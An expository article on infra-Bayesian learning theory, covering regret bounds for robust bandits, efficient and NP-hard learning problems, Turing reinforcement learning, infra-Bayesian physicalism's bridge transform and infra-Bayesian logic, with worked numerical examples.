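A class of hypotheses is learnable if some learner's average regret per round goes to 0 under every hypothesis in the class as the number of rounds grows. The learner may know the number of rounds in advance, but not which hypothesis is true. If a countable class is learnable, an infra-Bayesian agent can learn it by giving each hypothesis a positive prior weight and choosing the best policy under that prior. This works because the agent's regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most 1/w times its prior-weighted average regret.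 If that average is 0.001 per round, its regret under a hypothesis with weight 1% is at most 0.1 per round.

### Regret against a guarantee

Infra-Bayesianism measures regret against the reward that someone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis, which is a set of probability distributions, but not the adversary's choices from that set. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.4 for arm A and 0.6 for arm B. The best guarantee is 0.6, so a learner that always plays B has no regret. This is true even if A would give 0.9 in each of 1,000 rounds, which the hypothesis allows, while B gives 0.6. The learner then gets 300 less in total than it would have by always playing A.

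| Arms played | Total reward | Regret against the guarantee | Regret against the best arm in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 600 | 0 | 300 |
| A and B equally often | 750 | −150 | 150 |
| always A | 900 | −300 | 0 |

The learner that always plays B could have earned half as much again, but by this benchmark it has made no mistake.

How much the benchmark misses depends on the other hypotheses in the class. As Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret under all of them earns at least about the highest reward that any of them guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that A yields at least 0.85, which is also true here, the learner's average must approach or exceed 0.85.

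Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker benchmark because a learner can't always come close to the stronger one, the best policy in hindsight. They cite a 2021 result by Tian and colleagues that regret against that policy is exponential in the length of the episode in some environments where an adversary influences how the situation changes within an episode.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In learning theory, a trap is a mistake that no later action can repair. Suppose a learner must walk through one of two doors and cannot come back. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 in every round, and behind the other it receives nothing. The hypothesis class contains two hypotheses, which disagree about which door leads to the reward. Any learner picks the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 under one of them, so its expected regret over T rounds is at least T/2 under that hypothesis. No learner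 can therefore learn this class, even though both hypotheses are exact and one of them is true.

Theorems about learning therefore need an assumption that excludes traps. In a bandit problem, the same arms are available in every round, and the true hypothesis guarantees the same reward for each arm however badly the learner has played. In episodic problems, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. Neither condition holds for an agent that can break its own equipment or lose its users' trust.

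Regret against the worst-case benchmark also excludes some irreversible losses. Suppose B guarantees a reward of 0.6 but actually yields 0.9 until the learner first tries A, and 0.6 forever after. Trying A once loses the learner 0.3 in every later round, but B still yields its guaranteed 0.6, so almost none of this loss counts as regret.

### One of the sets must be true

Agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment, gives a stronger guarantee where it works. Kosoy and Pathak list obstacles to achieving it. In supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from examples, some problems are easy if a hypothesis in the class is correct but computationally intractable without that assumption. In bandit problems, agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class. With a million policies and a million rounds, the bound is about √(10^6 ×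 10^6), or a million, which is the most total reward possible if each round's reward is at most 1. For infinite classes, proofs show that no learner can succeed in general.

Infra-Bayesian guarantees avoid these obstacles by assuming partial realizability. The class must include a hypothesis whose set of allowed distributions contains the true one in every round. If every hypothesis in the class implies an average reward of at least 0.4 for arm A, but A's average reward falls to 0.3, the theorems no longer apply.

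A designer can always add the set of all distributions to the class, which cannot be false but guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Narrower sets support better guarantees but are less likely to contain the truth. The hope is that a class simple enough to learn contains a description that is true and still narrow enough to be useful. Whether it does depends on the world, so it cannot be settled by proving a regret bound.

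### The robust bandit game

Most of the theorems concern robust bandits, which Kosoy introduced under the name "imprecise bandits" in a master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A learner and an adversary play T rounds:

1. Before the first round, the adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from the class H. The hypothesis assigns a credal set h*(x) to every arm x.
2. In each round, the learner picks an arm x.
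3. The adversary picks a distribution from h*(x). Its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
4. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

The learner knows H, the reward function and T, but not h*. The guaranteed value of an arm x is the lower expectation of its reward over h*(x), and V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The benchmark is T × V*, so the regret is

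R_T = T × V* − E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T].

Kosoy notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), the journal version of the thesis, that the best arm in hindsight is not well defined here, because the adversary chooses outcomes only for the arms the learner plays.

The theory adds little when there are few arms, because Exp3, an older algorithm for adversarial bandits, already has regret of about √(KT) with K arms over T rounds. Robust bandits become useful when there are too many arms to try one by one and the learner has to infer from some arms what the others guarantee.

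Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The total number of trips is stable, but the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The road to each destination crosses another road with steady traffic. A driver's chance of meeting a red light equals the red phase's share of the cycle, and a driver who meets one waits for half the red phase on average. Suppose the steady traffic is half as heavy as the leisure traffic and each cycle lasts 60 seconds. The table gives the total waiting time in seconds per leisure trip.

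| Red light for leisure drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on both roads | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 seconds on the beach road, 40 on the cinema road | 11.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 |

The even setting has the better guarantee. To find it, the learner has to estimate the two stable totals but doesn't have to predict the split. If everyone goes to the beach all summer, the uneven setting would have saved more than three seconds per trip, but the benchmark doesn't count this missed saving.

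### Regret of about √T in linear problems

Kosoy's main theorem covers hypotheses that fix the average outcome through linear equations, as the traffic hypotheses fix the average number of leisure trips. Let D_Z be the number of coordinates that describe a hypothesis and D_W the number of equations. Up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T, the regret is at most

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T,

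where R and S describe the geometry of the class. The number of arms does not appear, so it can be infinite.

The algorithm uses optimism in the face of uncertainty. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays the best arm for that hypothesis. If the arm earns what the hypothesis guarantees, the learner is doing at least as well as the benchmark. If it earns less, the learner gains evidence against the hypothesis and eventually drops it.

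The factor S measures how squarely the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and the hypothesis restricts them to a horizontal line at height h. The adversary can choose any point on the part of the line inside the disc. For h = 0, S is 1 and that part extends by 1 on either side of its midpoint. An error of 0.01 in the height changes this distance by only 0.00005. For h = 0.99, S is 0.14 and the distance is also 0.14, but the same error can reduce it to 0. A learner therefore has to measure the height of the second line much more precisely to know what the adversary can do.

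R is a generalised condition number that is large when some coordinates of a hypothesis affect the outcomes much more weakly than others. Neither factor has a counterpart in the ordinary theory of linear bandits. Kosoy reports that lower bounds in the thesis rule out any power-law bound that omits either factor.

Sets defined by inequalities are harder to learn. Kosoy found that regret bounds are often poor in simple examples where each hypothesis bounds the average reward. This is one reason the outcome in these problems usually includes more than the reward.

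Another of Kosoy's examples shows how large the bounds are. Each month, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs for a patient with three possible symptoms. Two symptoms follow known formulas with five unknown personal constants, and the third is unpredictable. Here D_Z = 10, D_W = 5, S = 1 and R is at most 12, so the bound is about 4,600 × √T before constants and logarithms. If the monthly reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 21 million months. The learner may do far better, since the bound covers the worst case. Still, one can calculate this bound, and logical inductors have no such bound for theorems in general.

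### How hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy extended these results to a much wider range of problems. They generalised the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure that Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient rests on the idea that each action should either earn a good reward or produce information that helps distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

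Suppose the current estimate is that arm A wins 60% of the time and arm B 50%. A rival hypothesis agrees about A but guarantees at least 90% for B. Only playing B can reveal which is right. Let p be the probability that the learner plays B. Under the estimate, the learner's expected reward is 0.6 − 0.1p, which is 0.1p less than it would get by always playing A. The rival's guarantee of 0.9 exceeds this expected reward by 0.3 + 0.1p. An opponent divides its weight between the two hypotheses to maximize the average shortfall, but the more the learner's play would distinguish the two, the less weight the opponent may put on the rival.

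The measure of separation is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. It is 0.106 between a 50% chance and a 90% chance. The rival's weight times 0.106p must be at most ε², where ε is a chosen tolerance. For ε = 0.1, the weight is at most 0.095/p, and the average shortfall is 0.1p + 0.028/p.

| Probability of playing B | Average shortfall |
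|---|---|
| 10% | 0.294 |
| 53% | 0.107 |
| 100% | 0.128 |

The smallest value, 0.107, is the "fuzzy" decision-estimation coefficient for this estimate. The coefficient for a whole class, dec_ε, is the largest such value over all estimates.

Because hypotheses are now sets of distributions, the distance has to be asymmetric. If set A is contained in set B, data generated by a distribution in A can never refute B, so the distance from A to B is 0. The distance from B to A can still be large.

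The learner also needs estimates, which Appel and Kosoy get from a betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis, an idea they trace partly to logical induction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance between the forecasts and any true hypothesis is at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of hypotheses, however many rounds there are. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, this bound is 12.2. The 2017 theorem about incomplete models gave no rate.

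The 2017 market's forecasts could agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. To correct this, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the forecast exceeds the actual reward. With δ = 1%, the total overestimate over T rounds is then at most about 4.7 × √T, or 470 for 10,000 rounds.

If β bounds the total squared distance and α the total overestimate, the regret of the combined algorithm satisfies

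R_T ≤ 2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the regret grows roughly as √T. If it shrinks as √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) but Appel and Kosoy's lower bound grows only as √T, so the exact rate is unknown. The bounds are still close enough to determine which classes are learnable at a power-law rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, the algorithm achieves such a bound for some c < 1, provided the errors of the estimates also grow slowly enough.

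For linear robust bandits, this improves the dependence on D_Z from quadratic to linear. If there are finitely many possible doses in the doctor example, the bound falls by a factor of about 10, and the time before it becomes informative falls by a factor of about 100.

The result also covers tabular reinforcement learning, where the learner moves through a finite number of states and each action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. With L steps per episode, S_n states, A_n actions and T episodes, the regret is at most about

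L × √(S_n³ × A_n × T)

if the guaranteed reward of an episode is at most 1. The earlier bound of Tian and colleagues, scaled to the same rewards, is about L × (S_n × A_n)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S_n^7 × A_n. With 10 states and 5 actions, that takes 50 million episodes. Here too the benchmark is the best guaranteed reward per episode, and the environment starts afresh each time.

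None of these algorithms is computationally efficient. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve regret of about √T in the tabular setting.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a case of the linear problem in which an efficient learner does achieve regret of about √T. The arms form a ball in one space and the possible outcomes a ball in another. The reward is a linear function of both, and a hypothesis consists of equations

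Cy + Bx + d = 0

that the average outcome y must satisfy when the learner plays arm x. The matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown.

In their definition, an efficient learner runs in time polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that length times T^(1−α) for some fixed α > 0. Without this bound on regret, a learner that needed exponential time could qualify as efficient by delaying its calculation until it had so much data that the running time was polynomial in the amount of data, and its regret would still grow more slowly than T.

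The learner combines an arm x and an outcome y into one vector (1, x, y). The equations confine the vectors in which y is a feasible average outcome for x to a flat subspace, so evidence about some arms carries over to others. For example, if the adversary can produce the average outcome y for arm x and y' for arm x', it can also produce the average of y and y' for the arm halfway between x and x'.

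If the learner could observe average outcomes exactly, it could record the part of the subspace seen so far and add a direction whenever something new appeared. But individual outcomes are random, so it uses an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that grows in the directions for which there is evidence. A simple version of the algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each arm x, treat the outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid as the adversary's known options.
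2. If some arm has no known options, play it. Otherwise play the arm whose worst known option gives the highest reward.
3. Play this arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

This is again optimism, because the adversary may have worse options that the learner hasn't seen yet. Suppose the worst known option gives a reward of 0.7 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B, so the learner plays A. If the block's average reward is 0.75 and the average outcome lies in the ellipsoid, the learner has done at least about as well as the benchmark. If the average reward is 0.3, the learner has lost reward but discovered a new option. It lowers its value for A to about 0.3 and plays B next.

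Such discoveries are rare because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, and the volume's total growth is limited. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes and a trillion rounds divided into 10,000 blocks, at most 286 blocks can enlarge the ellipsoid. Each of those adds at most about n to the regret. Each of the other blocks, of which there are at most T/n, adds about √n because of random error in the averages. Ignoring logarithms, the total is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and the regret is then also about T^(2/3).

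The better version of the algorithm doesn't fix the length of a block in advance. It considers every possible outcome but adds a penalty for outcomes far from the ellipsoid. Let p(x, y) be the squared distance of (1, x, y) from the ellipsoid's centre, scaled so that it equals 1 on the surface. The learner plays the arm with the highest score

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ × p(x, y)],

and ends the block as soon as the number of rounds in it times p(x, average outcome) reaches 1. If p stays near 0.5, the block ends after two rounds. If p stays near 0.001, it lasts for 1,000. The learner therefore abandons an arm quickly after a big surprise and slowly after a small one.

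Each block adds at most about λ to the regret, plus 1/λ for every round in it. The number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T, so the total is about λ × log T + T/λ. Choosing λ = √T makes it about √T. For a million rounds, this is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have a lower bound of that order. Kosoy and Pathak gave their notes to the AI model GPT-6 Astra and credit it with the improvement from T^(2/3).

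Choosing an arm is the hardest calculation, because the learner has to find the arm that maximises a minimum taken over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints in any dimension. A 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

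The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the guarantee isn't useful at practical time scales. Even with two-dimensional arms and outcomes, rewards between −1 and 1, and S at its most favourable value of 1, the explicit formula in the proof allows an average regret of about 1 per round after a trillion rounds. The proof establishes the growth rate without optimizing the constants, so the formula probably greatly overstates the real regret. Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments that would show by how much.

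### Small changes that make learning NP-hard

The efficient learner depends on the two balls being round. Kosoy and Pathak show that several similar problems are NP-hard. In the table, a simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, and a polytope is any convex shape with flat faces.

| Arms | Average outcomes | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear | efficient, regret about √T |
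| simplex | ball | linear | efficient, using Exp3 on the corners |
| ball | simplex | linear | NP-hard |
| polytope, such as a cube | ball | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | trilinear | NP-hard |

In the trilinear case, the coefficients of the outcome may depend on the arm. Kosoy's regret theorem covers this case, so a learner could succeed with few enough observations, but it would need too much computation.

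The simplex of outcomes is the most serious exception, because it arises whenever an outcome is one of finitely many possibilities, such as the eight combinations of three symptoms. Under standard assumptions, the hardness result rules out a general method that stays fast as the number of possibilities grows, but it doesn't rule out a fast learner for those eight outcomes.

The proof for a cube of arms uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An arm gives every point a number between −1 and 1. The hypothesis ties the average outcome to the differences between linked points, so that an arm's guaranteed reward rises with the sum of the squared differences. The best arm is a corner of the cube, which puts each point in one of two groups by giving it either −1 or 1. Each link between the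 groups adds 4 to the sum. For a triangle, the arm (1, 1, −1) has two such links and guarantees −0.972, while (1, 1, 1) has none and guarantees −1. With 100 points, there are 2^100 corners to choose from.

In this example, the hard part is planning, which means finding the best arm for a known hypothesis. This makes learning hard too, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. One could simulate the game with the known hypothesis, let the learner play against the simulated adversary, and pick at random one of the arms it played. Since the learner's average regret is small, that arm would probably be close to the best.

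The converse is false. In Kosoy and Pathak's last construction, the hypothesis is a hidden group of k points out of n. The adversary must link every pair within the group and may link any other pair. In each round, the learner names k points and earns the proportion of pairs among them that are linked. Planning is trivial because someone who knows the hidden group can name it and earn 1.

Suppose the adversary shows the same network in every round. If the network contains a clique of size k, meaning k points that are all linked to each other, the observations are consistent with that clique being the hidden group, and the benchmark is 1 per round. Naming k points that are not all linked earns less. With k = 3, for example, naming three points with only two links between them earns 2/3. A learner with low regret must therefore eventually name a clique. Finding cliques is NP-hard, so no learner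 can do this efficiently for all networks unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

This learner sees the whole network in the first round and gets no new information from later observations. Its remaining uncertainty is logical, because the facts it doesn't know follow from what it has already seen.

### From linear problems to programs

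These learners work with credal sets and use lists of surviving hypotheses, betting markets or ellipsoids instead of the update rule for infradistributions. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post about the thesis, Kosoy explains that the thesis has "imprecise" instead of "infra-Bayesian" in its title because the algorithm isn't Bayesian in any non-trivial sense. The post leaves open whether similar bounds hold for general infradistributions. So far, the results fit Kosoy's view, in the disagreement with Demski, that good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a good update rule.

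Kosoy also describes the linear result as a "toy-model test" of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impossible amount of data, and leaves open whether linear algorithms will have a place in a final theory. The theory passed that test, but with simple hypotheses that describe averages of repeated outcomes or transitions between a short list of states. None of the hypothesis classes consists of claims about mathematical sentences, and no theorem here bounds how soon a learner would assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7.

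A hypothesis class broad enough for mathematics would presumably include short programs. The amount of data needed to estimate them may be manageable. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, but Appel and Kosoy's bound on the market's total error depends on the logarithm of that number and comes to about 700. However, their market keeps a separate bettor for each hypothesis, and no computer can track 2^1000 bettors.

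Some classes of short programs cannot be learned at a useful speed, even with unlimited computation. Suppose there are 2^20 arms, and each hypothesis is that one arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A short program can express any of these hypotheses, because it only has to store a 20-bit number. But a failed try rules out only one arm, so the learner needs about half a million rounds on average to find the right one, and each additional bit doubles that number.

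## How infra-Bayesian agents represent facts about computation

Kosoy has proposed three ways to give an infra-Bayesian agent hypotheses about programs. In Turing reinforcement learning, the agent can run programs on a computer and learns from their outputs as it does from its other observations. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, the agent has a joint belief about the state of the world and the outputs of all programs, and tries to determine which programs the universe runs. Infra-Bayesian logic is a formal language in which each sentence stands for a set of distributions.

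### An agent with a computer

Turing reinforcement learning adds a computer to an ordinary reinforcement learner. Besides acting on the world, the agent can choose a program, run it for a limited time and see its output. The prior includes the fact that a program always gives the same output. A hypothesis can use a program to describe one part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

Suppose a sealed machine runs a slow program P on a new number each night. It displays the number at 11:59 the next morning and lights a lamp at noon if the output was 1. The agent knows how the machine works, but P takes an hour, so the agent cannot finish running it before noon. Another program, Q, takes a second. The agent gives a 10% prior to the hypothesis that P and Q agree on every input, and 90% to the hypothesis that P's outputs are like fair coin tosses unrelated to Q's. Before running either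 program on the day's number, the agent gives the lamp a 50% chance of lighting.

When idle, the agent can run both programs on other inputs and compare the outputs. Each match doubles the odds that the programs always agree, because a match has a probability of only 1/2 under the rival hypothesis.

| Matches so far | Weight on "P and Q always agree" | Chance that the lamp lights, once Q outputs 1 |
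|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% |
| 5 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

After ten matches, the agent can run Q for one second and predict with near certainty what an hour-long run of P would output. A single mismatch would reduce the weight to 0 and return the agent's prediction to 50%. Both hypotheses give exact probabilities, so this is an ordinary Bayesian update. For hypotheses with Knightian uncertainty, the agent would use the update rule for infradistributions.

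Kosoy's argument for the approach concerns an agent that must also discover the lamp's rule. Suppose P is 30 bits long and Q is 300 bits long, and the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit. Each day's observation of the lamp doubles the odds of a correct rule against a fair coin, so the agent needs about 30 days to learn "the lamp follows P" and about 300 days to learn "the lamp follows Q" directly. But it can test whether P and Q agree without waiting for the lamp. Three hundred tests of an hour each take twelve and a half days, which fit within the same month. So after about one month instead of ten, the agent can use Q to predict the lamp in a second.

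The general goal is for the agent to exploit any true combination of a hypothesis about the world and a purely mathematical one. The number of outside observations it needs should depend only on the complexity of the hypothesis about the world, and the number of computations only on the complexity of the mathematical one. Kosoy stated this as something to prove and has called the idea half-baked. The calculation above also counts only evidence, leaving out the work of finding Q among 2^300 programs of the same length.

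### Beliefs that shift without evidence

At 11:59 the agent gives the lamp a 50% chance of lighting, and a second later it raises that to 99.6%, although nothing has happened outside the computer. This change would puzzle someone who could see only the agent's beliefs about the lamp.

Demski defends radical probabilism, the view that rational beliefs can change without a Bayesian update on any particular fact. For example, a person may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer opinion but no new information. A logical inductor's prices can also change this way. Kosoy replies that Turing reinforcement learning already produces such changes. The agent updates on evidence from computation, so the change looks unexplained to anyone who considers only the agent's beliefs about the physical world.

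Demski agreed that these shifts can be described as Bayesian updates on a hidden source of evidence, but preferred a theory that doesn't need to identify the source. The logical induction criterion is of this kind, since it rules out exploitable price changes whatever caused them. In Turing reinforcement learning, someone has to specify which computations the agent observes. Demski still granted that the proposal plausibly addresses logical uncertainty, which is a major reason for wanting radical probabilism.

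### Putting the world inside quotation marks

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renames these agents "metacognitive", because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps, and the new version is also meant for environments with them. The new version assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computation by trial and error, even if it cannot safely experiment on the outside world.

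Kosoy also suggests putting all beliefs about the world "inside quotation". No computer can run Solomonoff's universal predictor, but the hypothesis "the world is a random sample from Solomonoff's prior" is short. A program could draw such a sample if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about what programs output. The agent doesn't have an oracle, but it has beliefs about what one would answer, and each possible set of answers implies predictions about the world. If the world is computable, the agent then has an exact description of it and is uncertain only about computations. The true set of answers is uncomputable, so realizability still fails for the agent's beliefs about computations.

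This proposal has no regret bound. As a starting point, Kosoy suggests existing methods for learning automata, simple machines with a finite number of states. In these methods, the learner can make two kinds of query: it can ask what the automaton does with a chosen input, or propose a complete automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. The number of queries needed is polynomial in the number of states. An agent with a computer can answer the first kind of query by running a program. It has no direct way to get counterexamples, but Kosoy suggests that they could come from plans that perform worse than the agent's hypothesis about computation predicted. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also compares the framework with logical induction. Kosoy thinks logical induction may turn out to have a role in the framework but doesn't resolve some of the key questions.

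### Tables of outputs and states of the world

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) starts from a problem about the agent's place in the world. The laws of physics are simple, but to predict the pixels of a particular camera, an agent also needs a "bridge rule" that locates the camera and translates physical states into pixels. If the agent's hypotheses are about pixels, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is only slightly more complex than the ordinary laws. The agent would therefore have to take seriously the possibility that covering the camera with a towel changes physics.

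A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the universe as a whole and finds itself by looking for places where the universe runs the agent's source code. This requires a definition of what it means for the universe to run a program.

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ the set of possible outputs. The set Γ = Σ^R contains every table that assigns an output to each program. For two programs that output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one table is correct, but the agent may not know which. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states, which can differ between hypotheses. A hypothesis Θ is a convex set of contributions over Γ × Φ, which represents a joint belief about tables and states. As in the later treatment of Newcomb's problem, the probabilities in a contribution may add up to less than 1, and the agent minimises its largest expected loss.

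The bridge transform adds a third component, a set α of tables that the physical world doesn't distinguish from the true one. Suppose the true table is 11 and there is a screen in the world:

- If the screen shows both outputs, α = {11}.
- If it shows only the first program's output, α = {10, 11}.
- If it shows only whether the two outputs are equal, α = {00, 11}. The world then contains a fact about the two programs together but neither output separately.
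- If it shows neither output, α can contain all four tables.

In the formal definition, a contribution over triples (y, α, x), where y is a table, α a set of tables, and x a physical state, belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions. First, y must always be in α. Second, for any function s from tables to tables, replacing each y by s(y), discarding the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignoring α must give a member of Θ. In other words, if nothing in the world distinguishes two tables, swapping them gives something the original hypothesis still allows.

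The simplest case has one program with output 0 or 1, total Knightian uncertainty about which, and a known distribution φ_0 or φ_1 over physical states for each output. Let m(x) be the probability of state x together with α = {0, 1}, which means that the world reveals nothing about the output. Replacing every output by 0 shows that m(x) is at most φ_0(x), and replacing every output by 1 shows that it is at most φ_1(x). The highest probability that the universe does not run the program is therefore the overlap of the two distributions,

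Σ_x min(φ_0(x), φ_1(x)) = 1 − d_TV(φ_0, φ_1),

where d_TV is the total variation distance. For a screen that shows the program's output but is sometimes wrong, the formula gives the following values.

| Chance that the screen is right | Overlap | Lowest probability that the universe runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |

The definition needs Knightian uncertainty. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough, Kosoy replied that for a Bayesian, the transform roughly implies that all programs are always running. Suppose a program affects nothing and has 1,000 possible outputs, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.1%. If we replace every output with one particular output, the result must still fit the agent's belief, which gives that output only 0.1%. The probability that the world reveals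 nothing about the program is therefore at most 0.1%, even though the program is irrelevant to everything.

Averaging hypotheses can also hide a computation. Suppose the screen shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite bit under another. The universe runs the program under both. But in an equal mixture of the two, the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the output is, so the universe no longer seems to run the program. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis before combining them.

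### A program nobody has run

A hypothesis with total Knightian uncertainty about an unrun program allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the program outputs 1. A hypothesis can be more informative if it links the program to something the agent can observe. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gave the example of soap bubbles. If bubbles are round because a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume, seeing round bubbles is evidence that a program searching for a proof that spheres have this property would find one.

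The bridge transform doesn't make these beliefs sharper. Kosoy and Appel prove that ignoring α after the transform gives back exactly the original belief about tables and states. They also prove that when the agent learns a mathematical fact, it can remove the tables that contradict the fact either before or after the transform. In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked whether the theory helps with logical uncertainty, and Kosoy answered that infra-Bayesianism and Turing reinforcement learning already address it. Physicalism uses that treatment for other purposes without adding to it.

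The tables also assign outputs to programs that never halt. Kosoy argues that this is harmless because the agent will never see such an output and so remains uncertain about it. But mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program never halts. The Riemann hypothesis has had a computer-verified proof since November 2026, so a program searching for a counterexample will never find one. The probability a logical inductor assigns to "this program finds a counterexample" goes to 0 once the proof is in its list of theorems. An agent that learns only by running the search would stay uncertain, unless it also had a hypothesis connecting the search to the output of a program that checks proofs.

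The agent has a prior over hypotheses, each of which contains its own beliefs about outputs and how they relate to the world, and no separate prior over outputs. Kosoy wants this to be a simplicity prior, but the 2021 post doesn't define one. Kosoy described a possible construction to Filan that starts from Solomonoff's prior, in which each program defines a probability distribution, and lets the programs consult an unspecified oracle. Each program then defines a set of distributions, one for every way the oracle might answer. In a later comment, Kosoy still described finding the right prior for general intelligence as a big open problem.

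### More computation is never worse

The transform gives a lower bound on the set of programs the universe runs, but no upper bound. A closer look at the world could always reveal small-scale features that depend on further programs, so the agent can never be sure that a program is not running. When it considers the worst case, it must therefore allow for the possibility that only the programs it is sure about are running.

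Kosoy and Appel show that one can assume, without changing any decision, that a physicalist agent's loss never increases when the universe runs more programs. This monotonicity principle restricts what the agent can want. For example, if an agent cares only about its own experiences and can experience either a red room or a green room, having neither experience must be at least as bad as having only one, which must be at least as bad as having both. For such an agent, no outcome is worse than death, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse.

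People can easily imagine lives or worlds that would be worse than nothing, so the principle doesn't seem to fit human preferences. Kosoy and Appel consider several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that one should accept the consequence. A year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. By then, Kosoy had found no new problems with the theory but had made little progress on its open ones.

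Kosoy and Appel's main check on the theory is that it agrees with ordinary infra-Bayesianism where it should. If an agent is separate from its environment, has access to a computer, and makes choices that don't affect what the other programs output, every policy has the same worst-case loss in both theories. The two theories can disagree on problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor may simulate the agent. A selfish physicalist counts the simulation's experiences as its own, so it can suffer a loss in a situation that is only simulated. All the proofs assume finitely many programs, finitely many physical states and a fixed time horizon. Kosoy and Appel list regret bounds among the results still to be proved.

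### Sentences that stand for sets of distributions

In infra-Bayesian logic, each sentence stands for a convex set of distributions or contributions. "A and B" stands for the intersection of the two sets, and "A or B" stands for their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. A implies B if the set for A lies within the set for B. An agent could write its hypotheses as axioms in this language and give shorter axioms more weight. Adding an axiom intersects the agent's current set with the set for that axiom, so the agent's set shrinks as it learns more.

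If every sentence describes an event, such as "the program outputs 1", the connectives behave as they do in ordinary logic. There, "B and (A or C)" is equivalent to "(B and A) or (B and C)", but this can fail for sentences about probabilities. Let A, B and C be the sentences that a coin's chance of heads is 40%, 50% and 60%, respectively. "A or C" is the convex hull of A and C, which contains every chance from 40% to 60%, so "B and (A or C)" is equivalent to B. But "B and A" and "B and C" are both contradictions, so "(B and A) or (B and C)" is a contradiction too.

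The basic version also has no negation. For example, the distributions under which the chance of heads isn't 50% form two separate pieces, and their convex hull includes the distribution where it is 50%.

Kosoy uses contributions because they make contradictions a matter of degree. With ordinary distributions, "50% heads and 60% heads" is an empty set. With contributions, the probability of heads can be at most 50% and the probability of tails at most 40%, which leaves 10% for contradiction. For "50% heads and 50.1% heads", only 0.1% is left for contradiction. Small changes in the sentences therefore cause only small changes in their conjunction, and the semantics requires this continuity.

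On infinite spaces, "and" is not continuous. Let A_n be the sentence that an unknown number is exactly 1/n, and let B be the sentence that it is exactly 0. As n grows, A_n approaches B, but "A_n and B" does not approach "B and B", because the first is a complete contradiction for every n and the second is not a contradiction. The quantifier "for every" fails in the same way, since it is a conjunction of all its instances. "Or" and "there is" remain continuous.

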